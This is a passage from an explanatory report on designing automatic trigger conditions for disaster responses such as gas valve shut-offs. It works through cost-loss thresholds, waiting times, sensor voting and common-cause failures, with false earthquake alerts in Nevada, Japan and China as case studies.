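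A separate plan for flash floods worked less well in April 2026. Its monitoring combined rainfall forecasts with forecast and observed water levels. According to the UN's World Food Programme (WFP), by the time the agencies confirmed that the trigger had been reached in Moulavibazar, on 28 April, the river had passed its danger level and the crop fields were under water. This was a missed activation for the crops. Observed flooding is a poor choice of measured quantity for a plan meant to act before a flood, even if the gauge is reliable.

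The agencies' use of "active" could also confuse a designer. *Anticipatory Action Mechanism in 2026* (Anticipatory Action Technical Working Group, 2026) describes 24 plans in Bangladesh as "active" in May 2026, meaning they were waiting for their triggers. A list from OCHA (2026) marks Burkina Faso's drought plan "Active" and Chad's "Triggered". An operator who saw "active" on a gas controller's screen might well think the valves were closing, so "armed" and "triggered" are safer labels.

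### Rules, scores and plain instructions

A designer can state a trigger condition as a fixed rule, as a limit on a score from a learned model, or as an instruction in ordinary language. For the gas district, the three might read:

- Close the valves if at least 3 of 12 seismometers measure 200 gal or more.
- Close the valves if the neural network's damage score exceeds 0.9.
- Close the valves if the earthquake has probably broken gas pipes.

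The fixed rule is by far the easiest to check. Each seismometer is either below the limit or not, so 12 of them can produce 4,096 combinations, and a laptop can quickly test them all. A reviewer can also check the controller's answers by hand. These checks show only that the software follows the rule. The A320's software at Warsaw also followed its rule, which was wrong for a crosswind landing.

If the trigger compares a learned model's score with 0.9, a reviewer can check the comparison but can't work out by hand what the score should be, so the score can only be tested on examples. A controller that evaluates its sensors every second does so about 1.6 billion times in 50 years, and no test set comes close to covering that many evaluations. After retraining, a score of 0.9 may not mean what it meant before. The trigger condition should therefore specify the model's version, and a new version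 should count as a new condition. A learned model may still be worth using if it recognises damaging shaking that a simple rule misses.

The plain instruction comes closest to what the owner wants and covers situations that nobody thought of, but it is the hardest to check. Two competent engineers could disagree about whether an earthquake has "probably" broken pipes, so a borderline test case has no agreed right answer. A language model applying the instruction would still have to produce an answer, which might change after an update. Google's "Be Ready" alert has a mild form of this problem. Its public description requires a "significant" earthquake without defining the word, so an outsider can't tell whether a given phone should have received the alert.

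Ordinary language is more useful for stating a trigger's purpose, which engineers can then turn into numbers. Wireless emergency alerts, for example, must meet federal criteria for an "imminent threat". McGuire and colleagues describe how USGS and the state emergency agencies translated that into thresholds of magnitude 5.0 and intensity IV for earthquakes. With these thresholds, nobody has to interpret "imminent threat" in the seconds after an earthquake begins, though anyone can still dispute whether they are the right ones.

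### A trigger condition for the gas shut-off

The gas company wants to stop the gas when an earthquake has probably broken pipes in the district. The fixed rule below is one way to do that. All its numbers are invented, and the threshold and the number of seismometers that must agree are placeholders until the designer has weighed the consequences of each kind of error.

1. Measured quantity: horizontal ground acceleration at each of 12 seismometers, counting only vibrations between 0.5 and 5 cycles per second.
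2. Threshold: 200 gal or more.
3. Place: the seismometers stand at 12 separate sites inside the district, and the condition applies only to the district's own valves.
4. Duration: a seismometer casts a vote when its reading reaches the threshold in at least two of five consecutive seconds.
5. Corroboration: at least 3 seismometers vote within 20 seconds of one another.
6. Arming condition: at least 8 seismometers sent valid readings throughout the minute before the first vote, and the system was not in maintenance mode.
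7. Authority: the controller issues the closing order itself. Only the duty engineer may switch it to maintenance mode, and any change to this condition needs two engineers.
8. Permitted action: close the district's inlet valves and call out the repair crews.
9. Expiry: a vote lapses after 20 seconds. A closing order lapses after ten minutes, and the duty engineer then deals with any valve that is still open.
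10. Reset: the controller never reopens a valve. The duty engineer re-arms it after crews have inspected the pipes and before the gas comes back on.
11. Missing data: a seismometer that is silent, frozen or out of range has no vote, and closing still takes 3 votes. If fewer than 8 send valid readings before any vote, the valves stay open and the controller calls the duty engineer, who can close them by hand. A dead line to the control room doesn't count as evidence of an earthquake. If the main controller fails, the second takes over, and if both fail, the valves stay as they are.

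The arming condition looks back one minute because strong shaking can destroy seismometers. Suppose all 12 are working when an earthquake begins, and it immediately knocks out five. A controller that counted only the seven still working would disarm itself just when the district needed it. Under line 6, the controller stays armed, and three votes from the remaining seven close the valves.

A lorry that hits one seismometer produces at most one vote, so the gas stays on. A fault like the one in Nevada would be more dangerous, because a communications failure that sent plausible false readings from three seismometers at once would produce three votes and close the valves. Line 3 puts the seismometers at separate sites, but they could still share a communications link.

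## Setting the threshold and the waiting time

The gas company's trigger condition still has placeholders for the level of shaking that counts as a vote and the number of seismometers that must agree. To fill them in, the designer has to know how much harm false and missed activations cause, and how often each will happen.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose the controller puts the probability of a damaging earthquake at *p*. Closing the valves costs C whether or not the earthquake is real, because crews have to relight the homes either way. Leaving the gas on costs nothing if there is no damaging earthquake and L if there is one, so its expected cost is *p* × L. Closing is the cheaper choice when

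*p* × L > C, or *p* > C/L.

With the district's invented figures, the cost-loss ratio (C/L) is $5 million divided by $200 million, or 2.5%. The controller should therefore close the valves even when it estimates a 97% chance that nothing is wrong.

Two users of the same warning can have very different ratios. A person who drops under a desk loses a few seconds. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) puts the cost of an emergency shutdown of a nuclear power plant at more than $250 million, so a plant may have little use for earthquake alerts. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) applies the same reasoning to forecasts of magnetic disturbances caused by the solar wind. Its basic model was useful to a narrower range of users as the disturbances became more extreme.

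### Why most activations can be false and still pay

The probability in the rule has to include the base rate, which is how often the disaster occurs regardless of any sensor reading. Suppose a single sensor controls the valves, detects 95% of damaging earthquakes, and triggers falsely once every two years (both figures are invented). Damaging earthquakes occur only 0.02 times a year, so the sensor produces an average of 0.019 real triggers and 0.5 false ones a year. Only 0.019 out of 0.519 triggers, or 3.7%, are real, even though the sensor raises a false alarm on just one day in 730.

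Closing the valves at every trigger still pays, because about 3.7% of closures prevent a fire and the break-even share is 2.5%. The avoided fires are worth 0.019 × $200 million, or $3.8 million a year. The closures cost 0.519 × $5 million, or about $2.6 million a year, so the net gain is about $1.2 million a year. The gain falls to zero if false triggers reach about 0.74 a year.

The same sensor can be a good investment in one district and a bad one in another. All the figures below are invented or calculated from invented ones.

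| Damaging earthquakes | False triggers a year | Triggers that are real | Net result per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 0.5 | 16% | $16 million gained |
| Once in 50 years | 0.5 | 3.7% | $1.2 million gained |
| Once in 50 years | 0.74 | 2.5% | About zero |
| Once in 50 years | 1 | 1.9% | $1.3 million lost |
| Once in 100 years | 0.5 | 1.9% | $0.6 million lost |

The 2.5% test has to hold for the weakest reading that can close the valves, because a designer who checks only the average trigger can set the threshold too low. Suppose that readings barely above the threshold cause 0.302 of the 0.519 triggers a year, and that only 0.002 triggers a year from these readings are real. Each such trigger has a 0.7% chance of being a damaging earthquake, well below 2.5%. Raising the threshold to exclude these readings would cut the share of earthquakes caught from 95% to 85% but increase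 the net gain from $1.2 million to $2.3 million a year.

### Acting on shaking too weak to do damage

Minson, Baltay and colleagues found that it works badly to alert a machine when the predicted shaking reaches the level that would break it, even with a perfect seismic network. They imagined a system that knows every earthquake's final size and position the moment it begins. Its predictions are still uncertain, because real shaking typically differs from the predicted value by a factor of about two.

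The simulation covers 10 million earthquakes scattered across California and a user who suffers damage when ground acceleration exceeds 20% of gravity. The table shows how the results change as that user demands more or less certainty. The last column applies the paper's formula to the gas district's invented costs, and the 84% is derived from the paper's result for another user.

| Act when the probability of damage is at least | Predicted shaking at that point | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Avoidable loss saved, after paying for the action |
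|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48.6% of gravity | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| 50% | 20% of gravity | 28% | 31% | 27% |
| 10% | 8.2% of gravity | 73% | 70% | 67% |
| 5% | 6.4% of gravity | About 84% | 79% | 74% |

The 50% setting misses so many damaging earthquakes because small earthquakes are so common. With each step down in magnitude, earthquakes become about ten times as common, but their shaking weakens only by about half. The system therefore predicts shaking below the damage level for a great many earthquakes. Only a small share of these cause damage, but they outnumber the large earthquakes that the system correctly expects to cause damage.

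The false alerts in this simulation all come from real earthquakes whose shaking stayed below the damage level, because the simulated system is never triggered by a lorry or a broken cable. A real system has those false triggers as well, so a low threshold produces more false alerts than the table suggests. Minson still thinks a low threshold is worthwhile for actions that do little harm if the alert is false. According to PreventionWeb's summary of the finding, *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms*, a user who wants an excellent chance of a warning for two damaging earthquakes a decade should expect about four false alerts. She called that "a small price to pay" where the benefit is large, as when a train slows down and avoids a derailment.

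### A learned detector for eruptions

*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) weighs costs and losses for a machine-learned detector at five volcanoes. Every ten minutes, the model uses the last 96 hours of ground vibration to produce a score between 0 and 1 for an eruption in the next 48 hours. The study assumes that when the score passes a threshold, the authorities clear the area and nobody gets hurt.

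One of the volcanoes is Whakaari, a New Zealand island where an eruption killed 22 people in December 2019. On data not used in its training, the model anticipated four of five eruptions and produced about 15 days of false warning a year. These figures come from the researchers' own account in Hindustan Times, *Earlier volcano warnings could mean more false alarms*. The number of warning days depends on the settings. Ardid and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.7 with a five-day hold, which keeps a warning in place until the score has stayed low for several days. Warnings then covered 118 of 1,645 days, or about 26 days a year, counting both correct and false warnings.

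In one comparison, the study assumes that each false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a catastrophic loss of $20 million. An average miss then costs $4 million, so the cost-loss ratio is 12.5%. The best threshold for the model's score at Whakaari was about 0.89, which can exceed this ratio because the score is only a proxy for a probability. At a more cautious threshold of 0.6, acting on the model would have cut losses at Whakaari by 36% compared with never acting. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, losses would have fallen by an estimated 90%, despite 40 false alarms.

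These results support a low tolerance for misses, but they are weak evidence of how much a working system would save. The Ontake figure rests on a single eruption. Ardid and colleagues also acknowledge that the best thresholds are known only in hindsight. They advise agencies to start with a threshold of about 0.65 to 0.70, where the forecasts kept their value under a wide range of assumed costs.

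It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from machine learning. The study compared its models with a plain measure of how strongly the ground vibrates. At Whakaari, a model trained on several other volcanoes saved $300 million and the plain measure saved $187 million. (Both figures must be based on larger losses than those above, since five misses at $20 million would cost only $100 million.) At Bezymianny in Russia, a model of the same kind saved $285 million and the plain measure saved $284 million, while a model tailored to that volcano did worse than the plain measure. An owner there could use the plain measure, which is much easier to check, and save almost as much as with the best model.

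### What the sum leaves out

The $1.2 million annual gain in the gas district is a long-run average, and the gas company's managers may never see it. If damaging earthquakes arrive at random once in 50 years on average, the chance of having none in a given 20 years is about two in three. In that case, the company would have spent $50 million on false activations and prevented no fires. In the eruption study at Ruapehu, a New Zealand volcano with ski fields, the record also ended after a long period without a serious eruption, and by then acting on the forecasts had cost more than doing nothing.

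The people who pay for false activations are often not the people the system protects. At Whakaari, closing the island costs tour operators their income, while a missed eruption kills visitors and guides. Suppose the gas company pays the whole $5 million for relighting the district but would bear only $50 million of the fire losses, with residents and insurers bearing the rest. The company's cost-loss ratio is then 10%, so it would leave the gas on at a 3.7% chance of an earthquake, although the district as a whole would be better off with the valves closed. A regulator may have to set the threshold or make the company liable for more of the loss.

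Putting a price on deaths also changes the threshold. Ardid and colleagues cite official values of $2.7 million per life in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States. If the fires in the invented district would also kill ten people, the American value lowers the threshold from 2.5% to 1.5%, and the New Zealand value lowers it to 2.2%. The ratio can also change with the season, which a fixed threshold doesn't account for. Ruapehu has about 10,000 visitors a day in the ski season, so a missed eruption would do far more harm then than in a quiet month.

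The effect of lost trust is the hardest to estimate, and it wouldn't need to be large to matter. If residents learned to bypass the valves after several cold nights, and each closure then prevented a third less fire damage, the net gain in the gas district would disappear. Operators can also switch the system off, and they are probably most tempted to after a run of activations. That could be during a series of aftershocks, when another damaging earthquake is unusually likely.

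### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

People may become less likely to respond to warnings after repeated false alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The evidence for it is mixed. Ardid and colleagues cite studies of tornado warnings that support it, and others that found no such effect on whether people protect themselves. They point out that people still evacuate after tsunami warnings despite high rates of false alarms. They conclude that a warning's credibility depends on communication and trust in the institution, as well as on how often it is wrong.

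The tsunami example shows that frequent false alarms don't always destroy compliance, but the same communities might respond even better with fewer of them. Both sets of findings could be correct if people forgive false alarms from an agency they trust. For earthquake alerts, McGuire and colleagues say that the consequences of warning too many people are not yet well understood.

Some officials see a benefit in unnecessary alerts. After the June 2026 earthquake that set off phones in Oakland and Berkeley, a USGS scientist told ABC7 San Francisco that an alert for shaking too weak to feel still gives people good practice for a major earthquake. The claim is plausible for an action that takes a few seconds, but he offered no data on whether people respond better the next time.

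Missed disasters also damage trust. Ardid and colleagues contrast the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, with the failure to warn people at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia. Later reviewers judged the evacuation justified even though no major eruption followed, whereas the failure to warn drew lasting criticism. Ardid and colleagues suggest presenting volcano alerts as a raised level of risk, as fire-danger ratings do, so that a quiet day after an alert doesn't look like a failed prediction. Keeping a warning active for several days also helps, because a score that rises and falls by the hour then triggers fewer separate alarms.

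This research concerns people who receive warnings. Repeated closures don't make a valve less responsive, so warning fatigue in the gas district would affect the duty engineer in the control room, who can put the controller into maintenance mode. The company should therefore record how long the system spends in that mode and why.

### Waiting as a second threshold

The designer also has to decide how long the system may collect readings before it acts. This waiting time is in effect a second threshold, because a reading can be strong enough to justify action but come too early to trust.

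Waiting two more seconds could have prevented a false earthquake alert in China. At 8:26 on the morning of 24 August 2026, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck Yibin, in Sichuan province. Five seconds later, the Institute of Care-life, a disaster-reduction laboratory in Chengdu, issued an alert for magnitude 7.7, which would have released about 30,000 times as much energy. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) reports that many users panicked. The institute's software lowered its estimate to 6.4 at six seconds and 3.7 at seven, then raised it to 4.1 at eight seconds before settling at 3.9. By seven seconds, the estimate was too low to trigger an alert through any of ShakeAlert's delivery channels. The institute apologised and promised to investigate, but said that some error is inevitable when software issues a warning before an earthquake has finished.

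The China Earthquake Administration said two days later that the institute should not have issued any alert. According to its statement, as reported by Global Times, the institute had agreements to pass on official alerts in Sichuan and Xinjiang but no right to issue its own. It had nevertheless done so in several other provinces in 2026. After it failed to correct this, the Sichuan authorities ended its agreement on 22 July. A month later, its false alert still reached Honor, Vivo and Meizu phones and one brand of smartwatch across the country, under the name of the official warning network. The official network had sent its own alert to more than 10 million users six seconds after the earthquake began. Global Times is a state-run newspaper and gives only the administration's side of the dispute over authority. But if this account is right, phones kept accepting the institute's messages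 after it had lost its authority. A longer wait would have corrected the magnitude, but enforcing the ban would have required a technical block on the institute's messages.

A designer can estimate how long to wait with a variation on the cost-loss rule. It assumes that the next reading will settle whether the disaster is real, and that if it is, acting after that reading instead of now adds a loss D. Acting now costs C. Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × (C + D), because the system then acts only if the disaster is real. Waiting therefore has the lower expected cost when *p* < C/(C + D). In the gas district, if a ten-second delay in a damaging earthquake allows an extra $4 million of fire damage (another invented figure), the limit is 5/9, or about 56%. At a probability of 30%, the controller should wait for the next reading, and at 60% it should close the valves at once. For a train,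 C is a short delay and D may be a derailment, so the limit is close to zero and braking on the first estimate makes sense.

ShakeAlert varies the waiting time by distance. Under a procedure called Alert Pause, it limits alerts to a radius of 100 km during the first five seconds. ShakeAlert's engineers added the procedure when they changed how the fastest algorithm weighs its stations. That change lets the magnitude estimate grow faster in a large earthquake, but it also tends to make early estimates too high. People near the epicentre don't have time to wait for a better estimate. Strong shaking takes nearly 30 seconds to travel 100 km, so people farther away lose little by waiting five seconds.

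McGuire and colleagues describe three earthquakes in which the pause helped:

| Earthquake | Actual magnitude | First estimate | Estimate 5 seconds later | Alerts that the pause prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prattville, May 2023 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 5.5 | Wireless emergency alerts in Sacramento |
| Ojai, August 2023 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 5.7 | App alerts in San Diego, Fresno and Salinas |
| El Centro, February 2024 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 | App alerts in Los Angeles |

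The estimates for Ojai and El Centro were still well above the actual magnitude after five seconds, so the pause reduces unnecessary alerts but doesn't eliminate them. The engineers chose the pause's settings based on how the system performed in 2021 and 2022, and say they may need to reconsider those settings. In Sichuan, a similar pause would have kept the magnitude 7.7 alert from spreading nationwide, although people near Yibin would still have received it.

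ShakeAlert's engineers test each new version on two measures to keep the system from alerting too readily or too slowly. The first is the share of strongly shaken places that get at least ten seconds of warning. The second is roughly the share of wireless alerts that arrive before noticeable shaking, which falls when the system alerts places that barely shake. Software that warned everyone would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. A new version should improve the first without making the second much worse.

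Some uncertainty disappears only with time. *Seismogeodetic P‐wave Amplitude* found that earthquakes above magnitude 7.5 look alike in the first three to five seconds, and attributes this to how large earthquakes grow, so better sensors alone would not solve the problem. A low threshold can help, because a user who acts on weak predicted shaking doesn't need to know how large the earthquake will become. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, found that users with lower thresholds get longer and more dependable warnings. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* reached a similar result by simulating the February 2023 Turkish earthquakes with a dense seismic network. Alerts set for weak or light shaking gave up to 20 to 30 seconds of warning in places that later shook strongly, although the fastest algorithm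 underestimated the largest earthquakes.

### Deciding after every reading

With a fixed pause, the system waits as long on a clear signal as on a doubtful one. Sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, shortens the wait when the signal is clear. The designer sets an upper and a lower threshold for the probability of disaster. After each reading, the system acts if the probability is above the upper threshold, dismisses the signal if it is below the lower one, and otherwise takes another reading.

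Each reading multiplies the odds of a disaster by how many times as likely that reading is in a disaster as in a harmless event. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of the tremors that wake the gas controller are damaging, so the odds start at 1 to 99. The controller closes the valves above 50% and dismisses the tremor below 0.1%. The first reading is six times as likely in a damaging earthquake as in a harmless tremor, which raises the odds to 6 to 99, or about 6%. That is above the cost-loss ratio of 2.5%, but the controller can wait for more readings. Two more like the first raise the probability to 27% and then 69%, and the valves close. If those two readings had each been 20 times as likely in a harmless tremor, the probability would have fallen to 0.3% and then to less than 0.02%, and the gas would have stayed on.

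The test also needs a deadline, or an unclear signal could keep the controller waiting while fires spread. At the deadline, the controller can no longer wait for another reading, so the ordinary cost-loss rule applies again and it should close the valves if the probability is above 2.5%. The upper limit should therefore fall towards 2.5% as the deadline approaches.

Multiplying the odds in this way is valid only if each reading adds new evidence. A broken seismometer that sends the same false value every second would raise the controller's probability estimate from 1% to 69% in three readings. Waiting longer would only increase the error, and a second seismometer would be more useful than another reading from the first.

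## Combining sensors so that one fault cannot start the system

A gas company that relies on one sensor closes its valves whenever that sensor gives a false alarm, which in the invented district happens once every two years. The usual remedy is voting, in which the system acts only if at least k of n sensors agree. Under a 2-out-of-3 rule, the valves close when at least two of the three sensors report damaging shaking.

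### How many sensors should agree

Suppose the company installs three sensors like the one it had, each with 0.5 false trips a year and a 5% chance of missing a damaging earthquake. Suppose also that a false trip lasts an hour (another invented figure) and, for now, that the sensors fail independently.

If any one sensor can shut off the gas, the three sensors' false trips add up to 1.5 false activations a year. The system misses an earthquake only when all three sensors miss it, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If all three must agree, false activations practically disappear. But the gas then stays on if even one sensor misses the earthquake, which happens in 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of damaging earthquakes.

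The 2-out-of-3 rule takes two steps to work out. Call the false-trip rate of one sensor λ and the length of a trip τ. One of the three sensors trips first, which happens 3λ times a year. While that trip lasts, one of the other two must trip as well, which has a probability of about 2λτ. The rate of false activations is the product:

3λ × 2λτ = 6λ²τ

When λ is 0.5 a year and τ is one hour (1/8,760 of a year), the rate is 0.00017 a year, or once in about 5,800 years. The system misses an earthquake when at least two sensors miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%.

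| Rule | False activations a year | Damaging earthquakes missed | Net result per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.5 | 5% | $1.2 million gained |
| 1 out of 3 | 1.5 | 0.01% | $3.6 million lost |
| 2 out of 3 | 0.00017 | 0.7% | $3.9 million gained |
| 3 out of 3 | 0.000000005 | 14% | $3.3 million gained |

The strictest rule performs worse than the 2-out-of-3 rule because it misses one earthquake in seven to prevent false activations that were already very rare. Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the general pattern. A k-out-of-n system still activates when needed if up to n − k sensors fail to respond, and it does not activate falsely if up to k − 1 sensors trip by mistake. A 2-out-of-3 system can therefore tolerate one fault of either kind.

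How long a false trip lasts matters as much as the number of sensors. If a faulty sensor stays tripped for a month before anyone repairs it, the same formula gives one false activation every eight years. When only one sensor trips, the system should therefore call out a technician without closing the valves.

### When sensors fail together

The figure of once in 5,800 years is not credible, because it assumes that the sensors never share a fault. A common-cause failure is one fault that makes several supposedly independent parts fail together, such as a bad power supply that feeds all three sensors. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, note that such failures can defeat redundancy, and that the nuclear industry led the work on modelling them from 1975.

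The simplest model assumes that a fixed share of each sensor's false trips, called β, strikes all the sensors at once. The rate for 2 out of 3 becomes:

6[(1 − β)λ]²τ + βλ

If β is 5%, the first term is 0.00015 and the second is 0.025. The system then activates falsely about once in 40 years, 147 times as often as with independent sensors. Real earthquakes cause about 44% of its activations, instead of 99%.

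The net gain in the district falls only from $3.87 million to $3.75 million a year, and the system still has a twentieth of the false activations of a single sensor. More importantly, the shared term, βλ, doesn't depend on the number of sensors. The trigger condition drafted earlier requires 3 of 12 seismometers to trip within 20 seconds. If each of them also trips falsely 0.5 times a year, independent faults would close the valves once in 30 billion years, but shared faults would still close them once in 40 years.

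The industrial safety literature supports this formula, with some reservations. It follows from the general formula in Lundteigen and Rausand's slides, which build on their peer-reviewed paper *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (2008). One worked example in the slides omits a square, but the effect here is negligible. More importantly, their comparison of methods includes the PDS method, from Norway's petroleum industry, which doubles the shared term for a 2-out-of-3 system. With the same β, that gives one false activation in 20 years, and only 28% of activations are real. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* also reports weaknesses in the formulas then in use. The result is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

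The main standards give little guidance on spurious activation. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, classes a spurious activation as a safe failure. That suits a machine that is harmless when stopped, but each closure of a district's gas supply leaves 100,000 homes without gas. IEC 61511, the corresponding standard for process plants, requires designers to estimate the rate of spurious activation and consider it when choosing a design, but gives no method for doing so.

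β is the hardest number to find, and the 5% here is invented. IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating shared failures, but Lundteigen and Rausand warn that it may not suit false trips, because false trips can have different causes from missed activations. A jammed valve actuator, for instance, can stop a valve from closing but can't make it close too early. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) offers values and checklists for specific equipment, drawn from operating experience in the petroleum industry. A gas company would probably need records from its own seismometers to estimate β.

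A single cause can also make several sensors miss the same earthquake. If 5% of misses have a common cause, the 2-out-of-3 rule misses 0.9% of damaging earthquakes instead of 0.7%. The true share could be much higher, because an earthquake can cut the power to every sensor in the district at once.

None of these formulas covers harmless events that all the sensors report correctly, which Lundteigen and Rausand call false demands. Their examples are sunlight that sets off a fire detector and a real flame from a welder's torch. A quarry blast that shakes all three sensors would produce three votes even if the sensors were fully independent, so a designer has to estimate how often such events happen and add that rate to the total.

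### Five stations and no earthquake

The false ShakeAlert of 4 December 2025 shows how shared and separate faults can combine. At 8:07 that morning, the system announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake about 23 km east of Carson City, Nevada, and its automatic summary predicted moderate shaking in Carson City and light shaking in Reno and South Lake Tahoe (ShakeAlert, 2025). *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports that phones sounded alerts as far away as San Francisco.

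The system had a voting rule meant to prevent this. Jeff McGuire, ShakeAlert's chief scientist, said it needs data from at least four sensors about 20 km apart (Fox 5 DC, *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*, 2025). That morning it had data from five. The communications fault at Reno produced three of the votes, and either the broken seismometer or the station that picked up city noise was enough to supply the fourth. A single bad link had therefore left the system one false reading away from a public alert, and USGS says that urban stations often pick up local noise, though rarely strongly enough to matter. If the software had counted the three stations on the faulty link as one vote, the total would have been three and no alert would have gone out.

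Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said preliminary findings pointed to a faulty power system at one station as the source of the communications fault. Angie Lux, a project scientist at the Berkeley Seismology Lab, said the malfunctioning station had disrupted data transmission and that ShakeAlert should have discarded the bad data. If both are right, one faulty power system caused three of the five votes.

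ShakeAlert's fastest algorithm also requires detections from 40% of nearby stations, so stations that record no shaking count as evidence against an earthquake. USGS has not explained how the false readings passed that test. If the rule worked as described, the software counted at most 12 stations as nearby, because five is less than 40% of 13. Sparse coverage may be part of the reason, since ShakeAlert has nearly 1,700 stations in California, Oregon and Washington but only borrows data from Nevada. KUNR's *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (2026) describes a proposal to bring the system to Nevada, where more stations would make it harder for five bad ones to reach 40%.

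When a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck the same region in December 2024, ShakeAlert's final message used data from 31 stations. That message came 36.5 seconds after the earthquake began and 20 seconds after the first message, which presumably used fewer stations. Requiring data from 31 stations would have prevented the false alert, but it would also have made the real one too late for people near the epicentre.

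During the false alert, staff on duty checked the data and deleted the event, but only after phones had sounded. Operators then temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations, which was a reasonable precaution but would have been a risky permanent solution. On 13 April 2026, a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck Lyon County, where the software had placed the false one. Infobae's *Sismo de 5.7 en Nevada* (2026) reported that ShakeAlert sent warnings within seconds.

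Five members of Congress asked USGS which safeguards check unusual readings before an alert (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). The agency effectively answered in January 2026, saying that its controls had been insufficient and that it would change how the software recognises false triggers without slowing alerts. It called this analysis preliminary, and no fuller official account seems to have followed. In March 2026 the agency's automatic detection system posted several more Californian earthquakes that had not happened, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). The reported magnitudes were 3.2 to 3.8, below the minimum for every ShakeAlert channel, and phones received no alerts.

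### A real earthquake in the wrong place

A fault in the software that combined the readings caused Japan's false alarm of 16 October 2026. At about 12:38, a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck near Kamchatka, Russia, about 160 km underground. The strongest shaking in Japan was 1 on a national scale that goes up to 7, according to AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026). At 12:40, the Japan Meteorological Agency warned the public of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake and shaking of up to 7.

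The error took three steps:

1. The early estimates put the magnitude at roughly 6 to 7, which was about right, as JMA's data showed in UDN's *日本地震速報誤判9.9強震 手機警報大響、新幹線急停*.
2. The software then placed the source far to the east of Kamchatka and calculated the magnitude from stations about 1,800 km away from that point, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *日本气象厅称地震乌龙警报源于防误报功能失灵*. A magnitude formula has to allow for distance, because shaking fades as it travels. The farther away the software places the source, the larger the earthquake it infers from the same reading. It arrived at 9.9.
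3. The software moved the source to the northern Kuril Islands, much closer to Japan, but kept the magnitude of 9.9. It then predicted how hard such an earthquake would shake Japanese towns.

JMA had already adopted a safeguard against each of the last two steps. In July 2020, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake near the island of Torishima set off a warning for much of eastern Japan, where no shaking followed. JMA then changed the software to ignore stations more than 700 km from the estimated source when calculating magnitude. A 2022 system update dropped that rule by mistake, Jiji Press's *Programming Errors behind False Oct. Quake Warning in Japan* (2026) reported. In 2023 JMA also decided that the software must use the same location for the magnitude and for the predicted shaking. The programmers had not fully implemented this requirement, according to Jiji Press's Japanese report, *緊急地震速報「震度７」誤発表、計算プログラムにミス*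 (2026).

The 700 km rule had thus been missing for about four years before its absence caused a public warning. The loss of a safeguard that matters only in rare events is not visible in normal operation, so someone has to test for it after every update. In an earlier case in Japan, in August 2009, abnormal readings from a station in Chiba led to a false warning around Tokyo, and investigators traced them to faulty software changes made the day before, according to NOWnews' *日本全國嚇破膽！氣象廳誤發「規模9.9」地震速報 8分鐘後急撤回*.

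Voting among more seismometers would not have prevented the 2026 warning, because the readings came from a real earthquake and the same faulty program processed every vote. A simple plausibility check might have prevented it, because the magnitude of 9.9 exceeded that of the largest earthquake on record, which measured 9.5 in Chile in 1960. When reporters asked why nothing had stopped the 9.9 figure, a JMA official said the agency would have to examine the system's internal calculations.

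The evidence against the warning was also public. The blogger 秋山 (2026), in *【速報】マグニチュード9.9（M9.9）緊急地震速報 千島列島 気象庁から取消通知（筆者は初めて見た）誤報か？*, watched a live map on which the predicted waves spread across Japan while the stations hardly changed colour, and concluded that the warning was a false alarm. JMA cancelled it after eight minutes, the first time it had cancelled a warning sent to the public. By then, trains had stopped on a stretch of the main bullet-train line. The Straits Times' *Japan’s false 9.9-magnitude quake alert in October caused by programming issues* reports that JMA has since corrected both faults and added countermeasures.

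The same alarm exposed an unrelated missed activation. According to Jiji Press's *震度７の緊急地震速報取り消し* (2026), a fault in the mobile operator NTT Docomo's own system stopped it from sending the warning to its customers' phones. In a real disaster, those customers would have had no warning from Docomo.

### Thunder, vibrating phones and test messages

Android's earthquake system draws on far more sensors than any seismic network. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years and delivered alerts in 98 countries. Three of its 1,279 alerts up to March 2024 were false, according to Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, and the third followed a mass notification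 that made many phones vibrate.

In these cases, a large number of working phones detected real shaking. Comparing phones protects the system against one that falls off a table, but not against thunder that rattles a whole town. Timing can help distinguish the causes. Earthquake waves cross a town at several kilometres per second and thunder at about a third of a kilometre per second, while a notification makes phones in different districts vibrate at nearly the same moment.

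One false alert in 430 is a good record, but that rate doesn't measure misses, which include the system's worst known failure, in Turkey in 2023.

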